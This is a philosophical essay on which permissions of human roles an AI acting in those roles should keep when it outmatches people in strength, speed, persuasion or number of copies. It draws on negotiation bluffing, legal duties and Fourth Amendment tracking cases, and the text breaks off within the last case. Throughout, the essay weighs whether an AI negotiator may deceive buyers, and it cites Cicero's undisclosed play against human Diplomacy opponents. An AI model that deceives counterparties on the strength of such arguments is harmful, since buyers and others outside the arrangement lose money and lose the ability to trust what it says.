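# Which permissions of a human role an AI should not inherit because it is more capable

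## Why some human roles permit what is otherwise wrong

Many human roles come with *role permissions*, which allow their holders to do things that would be wrong or unlawful for anyone else. A boxer may punch a stranger in the face, and a defence lawyer may argue for a client she believes guilty. Philosophers have long argued about where these permissions come from and how far they reach. This now matters in practice because companies put AI systems into some of the same roles, and these systems may be stronger, faster or more persuasive than the people the roles were developed for. Somebody has to decide which of the human holder's permissions the AI should keep.

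A seller's agent is negotiating the price of a machine. Her *principal*, the person or organisation she acts for, has told her to accept anything above $80,000. The buyer, who is her *counterparty*, offers $85,000, and she replies, "I can't go lower than $95,000." This is false, and she says it so that he will pay more. If he believes her, he pays $10,000 more than a price she would have accepted. Getting $10,000 from a friend with a false statement would be seriously wrong, but her colleagues would consider this ordinary bluffing. May an AI agent with the same instructions and the same buyer say the same thing?

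In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood (2021) bases his case against lying in business on a similar example. Zach sells pharmaceutical packaging machines. Nobody has enquired about his firm's new model, and his boss wants one sold at almost any price. When Abe, a regular customer, asks for a discount, Zach falsely tells him that other customers are interested and that his boss forbids discounts. They settle on a 20 per cent discount.

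Most people seem to mind lying in a negotiation less than other lying. Sherwood reports a British survey of 240 people by Vincent-Wayne Mitchell and Joseph Chan (2002). Respondents thought it less wrong to lie about one's finances while haggling over a new car than to tell a waiter, falsely, that the soup was cold. The only lie they rated less wrong was lying about one's age to get a pint of beer. In a simulation by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker (2005), 96 business students played a manufacturer buying a part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 2 per cent told the truth, 43 per cent concealed it and 55 per cent lied. Sherwood concedes that the samples are small. The students' lie was also worse than a bluff about price, because it hid a fact that determined what the contract was worth to the supplier. People may agree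 that negotiators are allowed some deception but disagree widely about how much.

### What a role requires and what it allows

A *role obligation* is a duty that someone has because of the position she holds, such as a teacher's duties to her pupils. Michael Hardimon's paper *Role Obligations* (1994) attacked the voluntarist view that such duties bind people because they volunteered for them. According to the summary of his position in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), role obligations come from positions in a social structure, not from contracts. They bind whoever occupies a position because of the institutional goods it sustains, although the holder's acceptance still counts for something. *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), a reply in the journal that published Hardimon's paper, argued that a version of the voluntarist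 view is true. Sciaraffa argues in the *European Journal of Philosophy* that someone who identifies with her role has a reason to keep its duties, because doing so gives her meaning and self-determination.

An AI fits none of these accounts comfortably. It has not volunteered for anything in the way a person does. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) adopts the working assumption that current systems have no conscious experience. If so, an AI has no well-being that identifying with a role could serve. Baum and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty by starting from the principal's roles. In their example, the head of a research group hands her correspondence to an AI agent. Much of what the agent should do follows from her position before she has specified anything. Her institution has a norm of confidentiality, her post as supervisor commits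 her to her students, and her position as a researcher permits her to turn down journalists who write unasked. Baum and colleagues think these defaults are useful but unstable, because the principal may not notice that she has made a choice until she inspects what the agent did.

A journalist who is turned down loses little. Borrowing a permission to deceive is harder to justify, because the deception harms someone outside the arrangement. The agent's duty to her client explains why she wants to bluff, but it gives the buyer no reason to accept being bluffed, and a client who may not lie to the buyer himself does not gain the right by hiring someone to do it for him. Moreau (2023) describes the larger difficulty in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*: contemporary philosophers usually treat morality as what people owe one another simply as persons, whatever their prior relationship.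 On that view, the buyer has a claim to honest treatment, and the agent's job does not obviously remove it.

### Carr's poker table and Applbaum's reply

Albert Carr gave the best-known defence of bluffing in business in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. He argued that business, like a game, has its own code of ethics. In his view, the law sets the rules, and a manager who stays within them has met her moral obligations. He compared business to poker, where nobody reproaches a player for betting heavily on a weak hand. According to the textbook summary from Oxford University Press, Carr challenges anyone who wants business to run on ordinary candour by asking whether an honest poker player could ever win consistently.

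In *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*, Lee reduces Carr's argument to two premises, that bluffing is permissible in poker and that running a business is like playing poker. The argument then works only if business shares whatever makes bluffing acceptable in poker. Some likely reasons it is acceptable there are that players know the rules, choose to play, can leave, and can lose only what they bet. Later defenders of bluffing tend to claim less than Carr did. Thomas Carson, for instance, holds that people do not expect a negotiator to tell the truth about her negotiating position, and Alan Strudler defends lies about the *reservation price*, the worst price a party would accept.

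Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, examines lawyers, managers and public officials who claim a moral permission to treat people in ways that would be wrong without the role. He reviews their usual defences and concludes that institutions and roles ordinarily cannot create such permissions by themselves. Much of his argument consists of separating claims that sound alike. For example, a buyer may expect a bluff without consenting to it, and the rules of a game may allow a move that is unfair to the other players. Sherwood illustrates the first distinction with an example from Gil Hersch, in which someone whose commute forces her to live in a high-crime neighbourhood knows that she may be mugged but has not agreed to it. For Applbaum, harm done in a role could be justified by a reason that the people who suffer it could themselves accept, and the fact that the rules allow the harm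 is not enough to be such a reason.

This reply is stronger in business than in a card game, for two reasons. First, many people cannot opt out. A purchasing manager has to negotiate because it is her job, and a family without a car has to buy one from somebody. Second, the losses also fall on people outside the negotiation. If Abe pays too much for the packaging machine, some of the extra cost probably reaches patients and public health systems. Sherwood adds the case of a town whose main employer is bargaining with its workforce, where the townspeople have a great deal at stake but no part in the bargaining.

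His other argument against consent is less persuasive. He says that if both sides accepted that statements about price need not be true, they could say so openly. Zach would then have to tell Abe that his boss will not allow a discount, although perhaps she will, and the talk would lose its meaning and nobody would listen. But poker players openly accept bluffing, and their bets still carry information because a bluff costs money when another player calls it. A negotiator who insists that she can't go lower also takes a risk, since the buyer may walk away from a sale she wanted. So an openly acknowledged permission to bluff about price could survive. A harder test for it is whether the people it harms have had any choice in the matter.

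Sherwood partly concedes the case of the tourist bazaar. Everyone there expects lies, nobody needs the goods, and starting to haggle looks much like agreeing to the custom, even if grudgingly. Carr seems right about the bazaar but wrong about the naive teenager buying a used car, an example Sherwood takes from Carson. The seller may say the same words in both cases, but the buyers differ in what they know, how free they are to leave and how much they need the goods. Each of these is a candidate for a *supporting condition*, a fact that must hold for a role permission to be justified.

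### Four roles and their permissions

Negotiators are allowed to bluff. Debaters, penetration testers and competitors have permissions that seem just as odd from outside. Organisations hire penetration testers, the least familiar of these, to attack their computer systems and report the weak points.

| Role | What the role permits | The same conduct outside the role |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | Misstating the lowest acceptable price; feigning indifference; keeping quiet about the principal's deadline | Deceiving someone for money |
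| Debater or advocate | Arguing one side only; defending a view she does not hold; leaving the best counterarguments to the opponent | Misleading a listener who wanted an honest opinion |
| Penetration tester | Breaking into systems; tricking employees into revealing passwords; copying a sample of data as proof | Computer crime and fraud |
| Competitor | Taking a rival's customers; exploiting a rival's mistakes; driving a rival out of business | Setting out to ruin someone |

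People justify these permissions in quite different ways. The tester has the consent of the system's owner, usually in writing. The advocate relies on an opponent to supply what she leaves out. The bankrupt rival has usually consented to nothing, and people defend ruining him on the grounds that customers gain from competition. When an AI takes over the role, the case for keeping a permission to bluff could therefore be very different from the case for keeping a permission to break into a server.

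### Four ways of being more capable

"More capable" is too broad for this purpose. A *capability gap* is how far an AI exceeds the humans it deals with on one specific dimension, and four dimensions matter here.

*Strength* is skill at the task, such as finding the better move, the better offer or the flaw in the server. *Speed* is how quickly the AI acts and replies. *Persuasive power* is how far its words change what people believe or do. The *number of copies* is how many instances of the system act at once. In the machine sale, a stronger agent estimates more accurately the highest price the buyer will pay. A faster one answers each counter-offer before the buyer has finished thinking about the last one. A more persuasive one is more likely to make him believe the bluff. With ten thousand copies, the seller can make the same false statement to ten thousand buyers in an afternoon, which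 no human agent has done.

Any of these gaps can exist without the others. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster but can't persuade anyone, and a crude program that tries thousands of stolen passwords a minute is fast but has very little skill. This is partly because the gaps have different sources. An operator can get more copies by paying for more computing power, while persuasive power depends more on how developers trained the model. Greater strength can even mean less speed, since a model often answers better when it reasons for longer.

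Earp and colleagues describe an AI that is better than people in some respects and possibly worse in others. It does not tire, can hold many conversations at once without becoming less consistent, and handles more information more quickly than a human partner. In 2025 they also thought it might miss subtle emotional cues that a good manager picks up, and that its consistency could become a weakness in delicate, high-stakes situations. Such an AI would outlast any buyer in a negotiation but might still fail to notice that he was frightened of losing his job. Its speed therefore weakens the case for any permission that depends on the other side having time to think, whatever its other abilities, and a permission that depends on the negotiator seeing when she is doing harm may not carry over, because the AI is worse at seeing it.

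### Which norms belong to the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out an influential approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. It objects to the common practice of aligning AI with people's preferences, which change, conflict from one context to another, and can be morally unacceptable. An AI that simply served a seller's preferences would bluff whenever bluffing was profitable. The paper proposes that developers instead align each system with the normative standards proper to its social role, so the role would seem to settle whether an AI may bluff. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who does not pretend to know which of two hard choices is better for someone and who may refuse a request to harm others.

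They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, human raters compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. The raters mostly apply standards for an assistant, judging whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and their own tastes as users hardly affect their choices. Even so, the model is usually said to learn human preferences.

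Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate the standards, and they favour standards that one could justify to each stakeholder on grounds that none could reasonably reject. This is close to Applbaum's demand, and it gives the buyer a say as well as the seller. Where real negotiation would be too burdensome, they would accept norms that people would agree to if they did negotiate.

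The proposal does not settle whether an AI negotiator should follow the same norms as human negotiators. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example that self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. Some of those rules, such as advice on following distance, are based partly on human reaction times, so perhaps a car could follow more closely if it brakes sooner than any person can. Existing norms are a sensible place to start, and there is good reason for a car that shares the road with people to behave as they expect. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that norms should fit each system's scope and uses, which allows for different rules where a system differs from a person. Philosophers disagree about whether greater capability is a relevant difference.

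Earp and colleagues call it uncertain how far human norms will carry over to AI, since those norms developed when AI was largely absent. People bring familiar scripts to their dealings with machines, but they may also come to expect different things of them. Those expectations can change the effect of a bluff. A buyer who hears "I can't go lower" from a human agent may well take it as an invitation to push for a lower price. From an AI, he might take it the same way, or he might assume that the software is reporting a limit someone has typed into it, and pay. In the second case, the seller would be using a claim that the buyer has learned to discount from people but not from machines.

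## Whether greater capability should change what a role permits

Suppose the seller of the $80,000 machine can send either a human agent, who is allowed to bluff about the seller's lowest price, or a more capable AI. Is the AI's advantage a reason to forbid it to bluff? Some writers would apply the same rule to both. Others would allow the AI less, or in some roles more. Some think its capability matters less than who is accountable for it, and others would let it bluff but restore fairness to the bargaining in some other way.

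### One rule for people and machines

The fullest case for equal treatment is a work of legal scholarship, Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), which proposes a principle of *AI legal neutrality*, under which the law would not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. Abbott argues that unequal rules lead people to choose badly between a human and a machine for the same job. For example, a business that replaces an employee with a chatbot stops paying wage taxes on the job, so it may save money even if the chatbot costs slightly more before tax. He does not base the principle on fairness to machines, which in his view do not morally deserve rights.

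Accident law is often stricter with machines than with people. A pedestrian who sues a human driver usually has to show negligence, conduct below the standard of a reasonable person, but the maker of a defective product is liable even if nobody was negligent. Abbott argues that if courts treat a self-driving car as an ordinary product, they make automation more expensive even where the car is safer than a human driver. He proposes that courts ask whether a person who did what the car did would have been negligent, and hold the manufacturer liable if so.

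In the machine sale, neutrality would mean judging "I can't go lower than $95,000" by the same test whether a human or an AI says it. The buyer would have to learn only one set of rules, and the seller couldn't get laxer rules by switching between a human and an AI. A common rule also guards against self-serving restrictions, since human agents would profit from any rule that limited only the AIs replacing them.

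Under neutrality, though, people could still lose permissions they have now. Abbott expects AI to become so much safer at driving that courts should eventually hold human drivers to its standard. A driver who cannot stop for a child running out at night is probably not liable today, but he thinks she should be once an AI could have stopped. Similarly, if AI agents showed that sellers do about as well without false statements, it would be harder for anyone to excuse bluffing on the grounds that bargaining requires it.

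Abbott also treats neutrality as a default, from which lawmakers may depart for good reasons. For example, he says that even if an AI were more efficient at identifying and killing military targets, there could still be reasons to keep the decision with people. His principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a special rule for AI, but it leaves open whether a large capability gap is a good enough reason for one.

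Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, rejects an argument for treating humans and equally competent AIs alike. The argument starts from two doctors who are equally competent in every medically relevant way. On this argument, nobody has a reason to prefer either doctor, so preferring a human to an equally competent AI looks like prejudice in favour of one's own species. Semler imagines artificial agents that reason reliably about morality and act on moral reasons but have no conscious experience. *Indifference* is her name for the view that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious agent as decision-maker.

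Semler thinks Indifference fails because some decisions call for more than competent moral judgment. Human decision-makers can be wronged or harmed, and they feel emotions, while an artificial agent has at most something that functions like emotion. These differences matter when a decision is part of a relationship or when someone has to take certain kinds of responsibility for it. Semler concludes that there are grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions. She can't easily be accused of underrating machines, since she also argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that moral agency does not require consciousness.

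Her conclusion counts against treating AI and humans alike in every role, but it doesn't show that an AI should lose permissions because it is *more* capable. Her artificial doctor is no better than the human one, and her objection would apply to an AI of average ability as well as to one ten times better.

### Duties that grow with power

The case for restricting stronger agents begins with the vulnerability of the people they deal with. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argues that people acquire special responsibilities because others are vulnerable to their choices, even if they have promised nothing. He applies this to business and the professions as well as to families and friends. A blog post, *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, quotes his claim that responsibilities to a dependent party "both precede and constrain any bargain". If he is right, the custom of haggling cannot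 by itself entitle an agent to deceive a buyer who depends on that agent.

An agent's capability matters because it affects how vulnerable other people are to that agent. *The Vulnerability Principle*, another post on the same blog, describes vulnerability as a relation in which a person is vulnerable to a particular agent, with respect to some interest, because of some power the agent has. The buyer of the machine is vulnerable to the seller's agent because she can influence what he pays. If she is replaced by an AI that is better at influencing what he pays, he becomes more vulnerable, although nothing about him has changed. Power also determines who has to act. If an airline passenger stops breathing, the duty to resuscitate him falls more heavily on someone trained to do it than on the philosopher in the next seat.

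Such duties are limited by the sacrifice they require. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* discusses the widely accepted principle that someone who can fulfil another person's important interests must do so if the sacrifice is not too great. A negotiator who protects the buyer takes money from her own client, the seller, who may be vulnerable too. As *Professional Responsibilities* summarises it, Goodin's account of the professions is mostly about clients, who know less than the professional, need something basic such as health or legal status, and can't easily go elsewhere. A more capable AI would therefore owe more to the seller as well as to the buyer, and the principle does not settle how it should divide its loyalty.

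It is not always wrong to take advantage of someone's vulnerability, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in her opponent's defence, which nobody condemns. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* is sympathetic to Goodin but argues that he overstates his case, and that consent and reciprocity also help to determine what people owe. That seems right for adversarial roles, because if vulnerability alone determined what people owe, no company would be permitted to take a customer from a weaker rival.

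Courts have developed a more precise way to take skill into account. In *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), a truck driver challenged the jury instructions from his trial before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The trial judge had told jurors to compare the driver with a reasonable semi-trailer driver, taking account of what licensed drivers know. The driver argued that all road users have the same duty of ordinary care, regardless of experience, and that a standard based on each driver's skill would vary endlessly.

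The court disagreed. It relied partly on section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under that section, skill or knowledge beyond what most people have is one of the circumstances that determine whether someone acted as a reasonably careful person. The court also quoted a textbook that goes further, requiring a physician who knows more than other physicians to use that knowledge. But the standard for experts is still reasonable care. The Restatement calls extra skill "a mere circumstance for the jury to consider", and an expert has to do more because a reasonable person with her abilities would do more.

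In this form, the duty view is compatible with equal treatment. Human and AI negotiators could share the rule that they must not deceive a buyer who has plainly misunderstood the deal. If an AI could tell from the buyer's questions that he thought the price included installation, it would have to correct him. A human agent who had reasonably missed the signs would have done nothing wrong.

The analogy has a limit. Negligence law deals with people who carelessly expose others to harm, and a truck driver's role doesn't permit hitting cars. A bluffing negotiator intends the buyer to pay more, and if her role permits bluffing, it permits that intended effect. The rule about skill is therefore useful for judging the side effects of a permitted act, such as an unintended misunderstanding, but much less useful for deciding whether the act should be permitted.

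### Skill as a reason to allow more

In many occupations, more competent people are allowed to do more. A surgeon may open a patient's chest, but a first-aider who tried it would commit a serious crime. Similarly, state law requires a commercial licence for the vehicle the Wisconsin truck driver drove, and federal rules require applicants to have knowledge in twenty areas, including speed management and emergency manoeuvres. The training that subjected him to a more demanding comparison in court also allowed him to drive the truck.

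Abbott applies the same reasoning to machines. He notes that a significantly safer AI may be the best choice of driver, but existing law may keep it off the road. He even says it will be unethical to let human doctors compete with vastly safer AI. Someone who agrees could argue that people restrict one another's conduct largely because people make mistakes, so an agent that makes fewer should be free to do more. For example, an AI penetration tester that could reliably predict which attacks would crash a server might be safe to use on live systems where a clumsier human tester would not be.

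Greater skill supports a permission when the skill protects the person who bears the risk. A better surgeon's patients have fewer complications, but a better bluffer costs the buyer more money. The same increase in skill can therefore support one permission and undermine another, even within a single job. An AI that negotiates better may also be better at finding terms that suit both sides, such as a later delivery date in return for a lower price. That is a good reason to let it negotiate, but it has no bearing on whether it may lie about the price.

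Competence alone is not enough for the surgeon either, since she usually has the patient's consent and somebody has checked her training. Abbott describes a Chinese robot, Xiao Yi, whose makers reported in 2017 that it had passed the national medical licensing examination by a wide margin, but he adds that passing tests does not make something a doctor. Anyone who wants to give an AI a wider permission therefore has to show that it is more competent at the activity itself, under the conditions in which it will work.

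### Who answers for the AI

If a human agent lies to a buyer, the buyer may sue or tell other customers, the agent's employer may dismiss her, and she may feel ashamed. According to the fourth view, these pressures largely kept human permissions within bounds, and their absence in an AI should worry people more than any difference in ability. Earp and colleagues point out that people can hold one another accountable, whereas many writers doubt that AI systems can take moral responsibility. An AI also has no interests of its own to protect, which removes one motive for cheating but also the usual means of punishment.

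Abbott accepts that AI has no money and does not respond to the threat of liability as people do, so he would make the manufacturer pay. Nearly every commercial AI does have a provider behind it. Earp and colleagues compare the provider to the insurance company in the background of a patient's dealings with her doctor, whose interests may differ from those of both. But a provider can intervene much more directly than an insurer. After an update, the companion app Replika stopped returning its users' sexual advances, and some users reported distress. The provider of a negotiating AI could likewise change overnight how thousands of agents bluff, without asking the buyers or sellers.

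In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants can become fiduciaries when users return over weeks or months. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a trustee, who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. The developer controls how the system behaves, the user can't protect himself against the developer's choices, and he comes to rely on it. The relationship becomes fiduciary because the developer, by designing a system that presents itself as acting for the user, has in effect promised that the system will.

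Four duties follow. *Loyalty* forbids the developer to put its own interests above the user's, and *care* requires it to look for harms that users cannot see. *Good faith* limits the purposes for which it may revise the system. *Candour* requires it to tell users what they need to know, including later changes. Lange holds that a developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgment. He sees a similar conflict when a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The developer should remove the conflict or, failing that, keep it from influencing the system. If it can do neither, it should stop the activity.

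He also explains why the comparison with human professionals fails. Doctors and teachers exercise judgment within relationships whose terms they can't change on their own, whereas a developer designs the system that gives rise to the relationship and can keep changing it. On this account, a company in that position would not automatically inherit the permissions people gave to doctors or advisers, even if its AI's abilities were modest.

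However, Lange's duties are owed to users, and most role permissions allow harm to someone else. A seller who has relied on an AI for months may have a claim on its developer, but a buyer who talks to it for ten minutes probably doesn't, and loyalty to the seller might seem to favour bluffing him. The account is more useful when the buyer is also a user. If an assistant has advised him on purchases for a year and then bargains with him on behalf of a shop, its developer can hardly appeal to the permissions of an ordinary salesman. And if the buyer and seller both rely on assistants from the same developer, the developer owes loyalty to both. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work.

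Capability would still matter if someone were fully accountable for an AI's bluffing, because greater persuasive power can weaken that accountability. Buyers complain and sue only when they find out they were deceived. If an agent deceives a buyer so well that he stays content with his price, neither reputation nor liability restrains it. Accountability still makes a difference, since a poor chatbot that nobody answers for seems to have a weaker claim to bluff than a brilliant one whose owner pays for every loss.

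### Keeping the permission and repairing the conditions

Defenders of the last view start with why the permission exists. If bluffing does some good in bargaining, or one-sided argument does some good in court, it still does that good when an AI takes the role. An AI forbidden to bluff would also face human opponents who are still allowed to. These defenders would rather keep the permission and restore fairness another way, as when a strong chess player starts without a rook. The buyer could have his own AI, time to think before he answers, or the right to cancel.

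An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation quotes an account on which a dependency is open to exploitation only if four conditions all hold, the first being that the relationship is asymmetrical. This offers some support for the view that preventing exploitation does not require eliminating every difference between the parties, since removing any one of the conditions would be enough.

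*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) considers four responses to persuasive AI: prohibition, identifying AI agents as such, building truthful AI, and legal remedies. Two of these help restore the conditions for the permission. Identification gives the buyer knowledge he lacked, and legal remedies give him a way to seek redress afterwards. Prohibition and truthful AI remove all or most of the permission. The paper concludes that none of the four is airtight. This is a serious problem for an operator who wants to keep the permission, because the buyer bears the loss whenever the repair fails.

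### Objections to special limits

A trial lawyer loses no permissions for being good at her job. The best one in a city may cross-examine a witness as hard as the worst, and clients pay her more for her skill. One reason to treat an AI differently is that courts can hold a more skilled person to the same standard and still expect more of her, as they do with expert physicians. Some strong parties also face extra limits. Competition law places a special responsibility on dominant firms, and writers on asymmetric war ask what restraint the stronger side owes.

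A better answer, I think, would have to explain why the lawyer's advantage is tolerable, and scarcity is a large part of it. 

A highly skilled trial lawyer can take only a few cases at a time, most witnesses will never meet her, and the other side may hire her first. But an operator can give every buyer in the country the best AI negotiator at once. The objection that highly skilled people keep the permissions of their role therefore defeats the claim that an agent should lose permissions for having any advantage at all. It is much weaker against limits that apply only to large advantages that an operator can copy at will.

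Limits could also hurt people who have no other help. A tenant in dispute with a property company may not be able to afford a lawyer, and an AI may give her the first skilled representation she has ever had. If the AI may not bluff while the company's lawyers may, the rule protects the wrong party. Goodin's relational idea of vulnerability suggests in reply that the relevant gap is between the AI and the counterparty it actually faces, and an experienced legal team is not very vulnerable to a tenant's chatbot. The AI can also do most of what the tenant needs honestly. It can find the clause that helps her, work out what the company would lose in court, and avoid disclosing her deadline.

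The problem with this reply is that the AI would have to know who is on the other side. "The landlord" might be a company with a thousand flats or a widow letting her spare room. A limit that depends on the gap between the two sides is fairer than a uniform ban but harder to apply, and some weak clients will be worse off when the AI guesses wrong.

Finally, limits may restrain only people who are willing to follow them. Burtell and Woodside warn that if regulators bar commercial actors from some persuasive technologies, persuasive power may shift towards states or criminals. Limits on developers also miss people who use their own computers to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Lange leaves these people outside his account. This objection is a good reason to prefer rules that bind all competitors at once, and to let people use capable AI in their own defence. But it doesn't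 justify doing what the limits forbid. Fraudsters already ignore the rules against lying about a machine's condition, but that doesn't permit honest sellers to lie to their buyers, who are usually not the fraudsters.

### What the disagreement turns on

Whether greater capability should change what a role permits depends largely on whether the gap between an AI and a person differs in kind from the gaps between people. Abbott thinks AI needs suitable rules even if it differs only in degree from earlier technologies, and needs them more if it differs in kind. Burtell and Woodside observe that people have had thousands of years to learn one another's worst failings and contain them with laws, social norms and markets, while an AI may develop new failings faster than anyone can respond. Greater skill looks like a difference of degree, since weak negotiators have always faced strong ones. The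 best candidate for a difference in kind is the number of copies of an AI that can run at once. A political campaign needs volunteers to knock on doors, and some will refuse to repeat a message they find dishonest, but a campaign that used persuasive AI could reach millions of people without them.

People also disagree about whether the other side can know of the gap and accept it. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament of Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate in private. Its 21 human opponents learned only afterwards that they had played an AI. They had agreed to a game in which rivals may turn on them, but nobody had asked whether they would play it against a machine. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but they still would not have known how good the machine was at predicting their intentions, which was part of why it won. Lange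 says even regular users cannot check whose interests a system serves, and a counterparty usually knows less than they do. Consent is easy to obtain if it requires only a general warning, but it may be impossible if it requires a fair idea of the likely loss.

The remaining disagreement is about whether fair conditions can be restored once an AI has upset them. An operator can slow its replies or cap the number of copies, and experimenters have begun to study limits on the speed and length of what an AI writes. Strength and persuasive power are harder to offset. Giving the buyer his own AI helps only if it is about as good as the seller's and acts in his interest. If there is an easy and reliable way to restore fair conditions, someone who believes that power brings duties can fulfil those duties by using it, and the seller can still bluff. Otherwise, she has to choose between giving up the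 bluff and taking money from a buyer who had no real chance to resist it.

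## How to find what a permission depends on and choose a limit

The seller of the $80,000 machine can't restore the conditions that made bluffing acceptable until she knows what they are, and such conditions are rarely written down. People let negotiators bluff, brokers buy quickly and detectives follow suspects, and often nobody had to think about what made these things tolerable until an AI did them on a much larger scale.

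The five-step procedure below combines the philosophical arguments about role permissions with two legal scholars' accounts of what happens when technology removes a practical limit. No court, regulator or professional body has adopted it as a standard.

1. *State the permission narrowly.* "Negotiators may bluff" covers too much. "A seller's agent may misstate her lowest price to a business buyer who can walk away" names the act, the person on the receiving end and the circumstances.
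2. *List its supporting conditions*, the facts that justify it.
3. *Ask which of them the capability gap removes.* The answer should name the dimension, such as speed.
4. *Choose a response.* If every important condition survives, the AI keeps the permission. Otherwise someone can withdraw it, cap it, disclose the AI, obtain consent, equip the other side, or hand the step to a human.
5. *Set a date or a capability level for review.*

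Six supporting conditions come up repeatedly.

| Supporting condition | How it helps to justify the permission | Capability gap that can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| An able opponent | The other side can answer, resist or compete | Strength; persuasive power |
| Informed consent | The person who may lose knew the risk and accepted it | Strength or persuasive power beyond what she could have guessed |
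| Limits of time and labour | One person can affect only so many others in a day | Speed; number of copies |
| A neutral judge | Someone without a stake can reject a bad argument or stop an abuse | Persuasive power; speed, if the harm comes before the ruling |
| Detectability | Victims or outsiders can find out what happened | Persuasive power; number of copies, if they act under many names |
| Liability | Someone pays for going too far | Number of copies, if each victim loses too little to sue |

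To test whether a permission depends on some condition, one can look for a case between humans where the condition was missing and see whether people still allowed the conduct. Many people who accept bluffing a professional buyer object to bluffing a naive teenager who wants a used car, which suggests that the permission depends on an able opponent. But few people object when a well-rested negotiator faces a tired one, so the permission probably does not depend on equal stamina, even though an AI never tires.

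### Limits that nobody wrote down

Time and labour are the easiest conditions to overlook. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) points out that physical and technical obstacles discourage conduct by making it more burdensome, just as laws, markets and social norms do. People build some of these obstacles, such as fences, on purpose. Surden calls the rest *latent structural constraints*. They exist only because of the current state of technology, and they prevent some conduct without anyone having planned it.

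One of his examples is court records, which are public and may contain social security numbers and financial details. When the records existed only on paper, anyone looking for those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did this routinely, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. When courts put searchable records online, people lost the protection this effort had given them, even though the law had not changed.

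The absence of a rule is therefore weak evidence that people approve of the conduct. If no professional code limits how many buyers an agent may bluff in one afternoon, that is probably because no human agent could bluff more than a few.

Surden proposes three questions about any new technology. What effort or expense does it reduce? What unwanted conduct did that effort or expense prevent? How else could society prevent that conduct while still allowing the technology's other uses? The last question reflects a principle he calls "least constraint", that a new rule should stop only harmful conduct. Old obstacles usually blocked useful conduct too. The labour of searching paper files hindered identity thieves, but also a tenant who wanted to know whether anyone had sued her landlord.

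Surden also explains why a law may be a poor substitute for the obstacle it replaces. A speed limit deters drivers who expect a fine, whereas a car that can't exceed 100 miles an hour makes faster driving impossible. An operator who wants to restore a lost limit will usually do better to build it into the software than to write it into a policy. Surden leaves policymakers to decide which conduct is unwanted, and people who disagree about bluffing will answer his second question differently.

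*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) describes how American judges have handled the same problem. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the rules under it look arbitrary. Police need a warrant to search a home but not a car, for example. Kerr argues that most of these rules make sense as attempts to preserve an older balance of power. Judges tighten the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosen them when a new tool helps criminals to hide.

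The same reasoning can also restore a permission. If buyers acquire good AI agents of their own, a limit on the seller's agent may become unnecessary. Kerr also observes that judges do not respond to small changes. The Supreme Court held in 1927, and again in 1983, that officers do not conduct a search merely by shining a light into a dark place, even though the light helps them see. By the same reasoning, an AI that negotiates only slightly better than a person probably needs no new limit. Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the old balance, not that they succeed.

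### Police tracking, 1983 to 2026

Four Supreme Court decisions, the latest being *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concern the permission police have to follow a suspect in public without a warrant. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The justices held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. When the defendant objected that this would let police watch any citizen they liked, the justices replied that different principles might apply if technology ever allowed more sophisticated surveillance.

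In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's vehicle with a GPS device. The Supreme Court ruled on the ground that they had trespassed on the vehicle, but five justices also concluded that the tracking itself invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", which is Surden's point about labour. Simmons (2013) quotes an appeals court judge, Alex Kozinski, who identified a different condition. People could once shake off a human follower by travelling at night, taking a roundabout route or changing their appearance, but the satellites "never sleep, never blink", so the suspect was no longer an able opponent in the terms used here.

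*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone companies' records of which mast a phone connects to. The records located Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, about 101 times a day, to within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The police could also use them to trace past movements, so they no longer had to choose in advance whom to follow. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

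*Chatrie*, decided by six votes to three in June 2026, concerned two hours of phone location data. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's records showed a phone's position to within about 20 metres, roughly every two minutes. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 people, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

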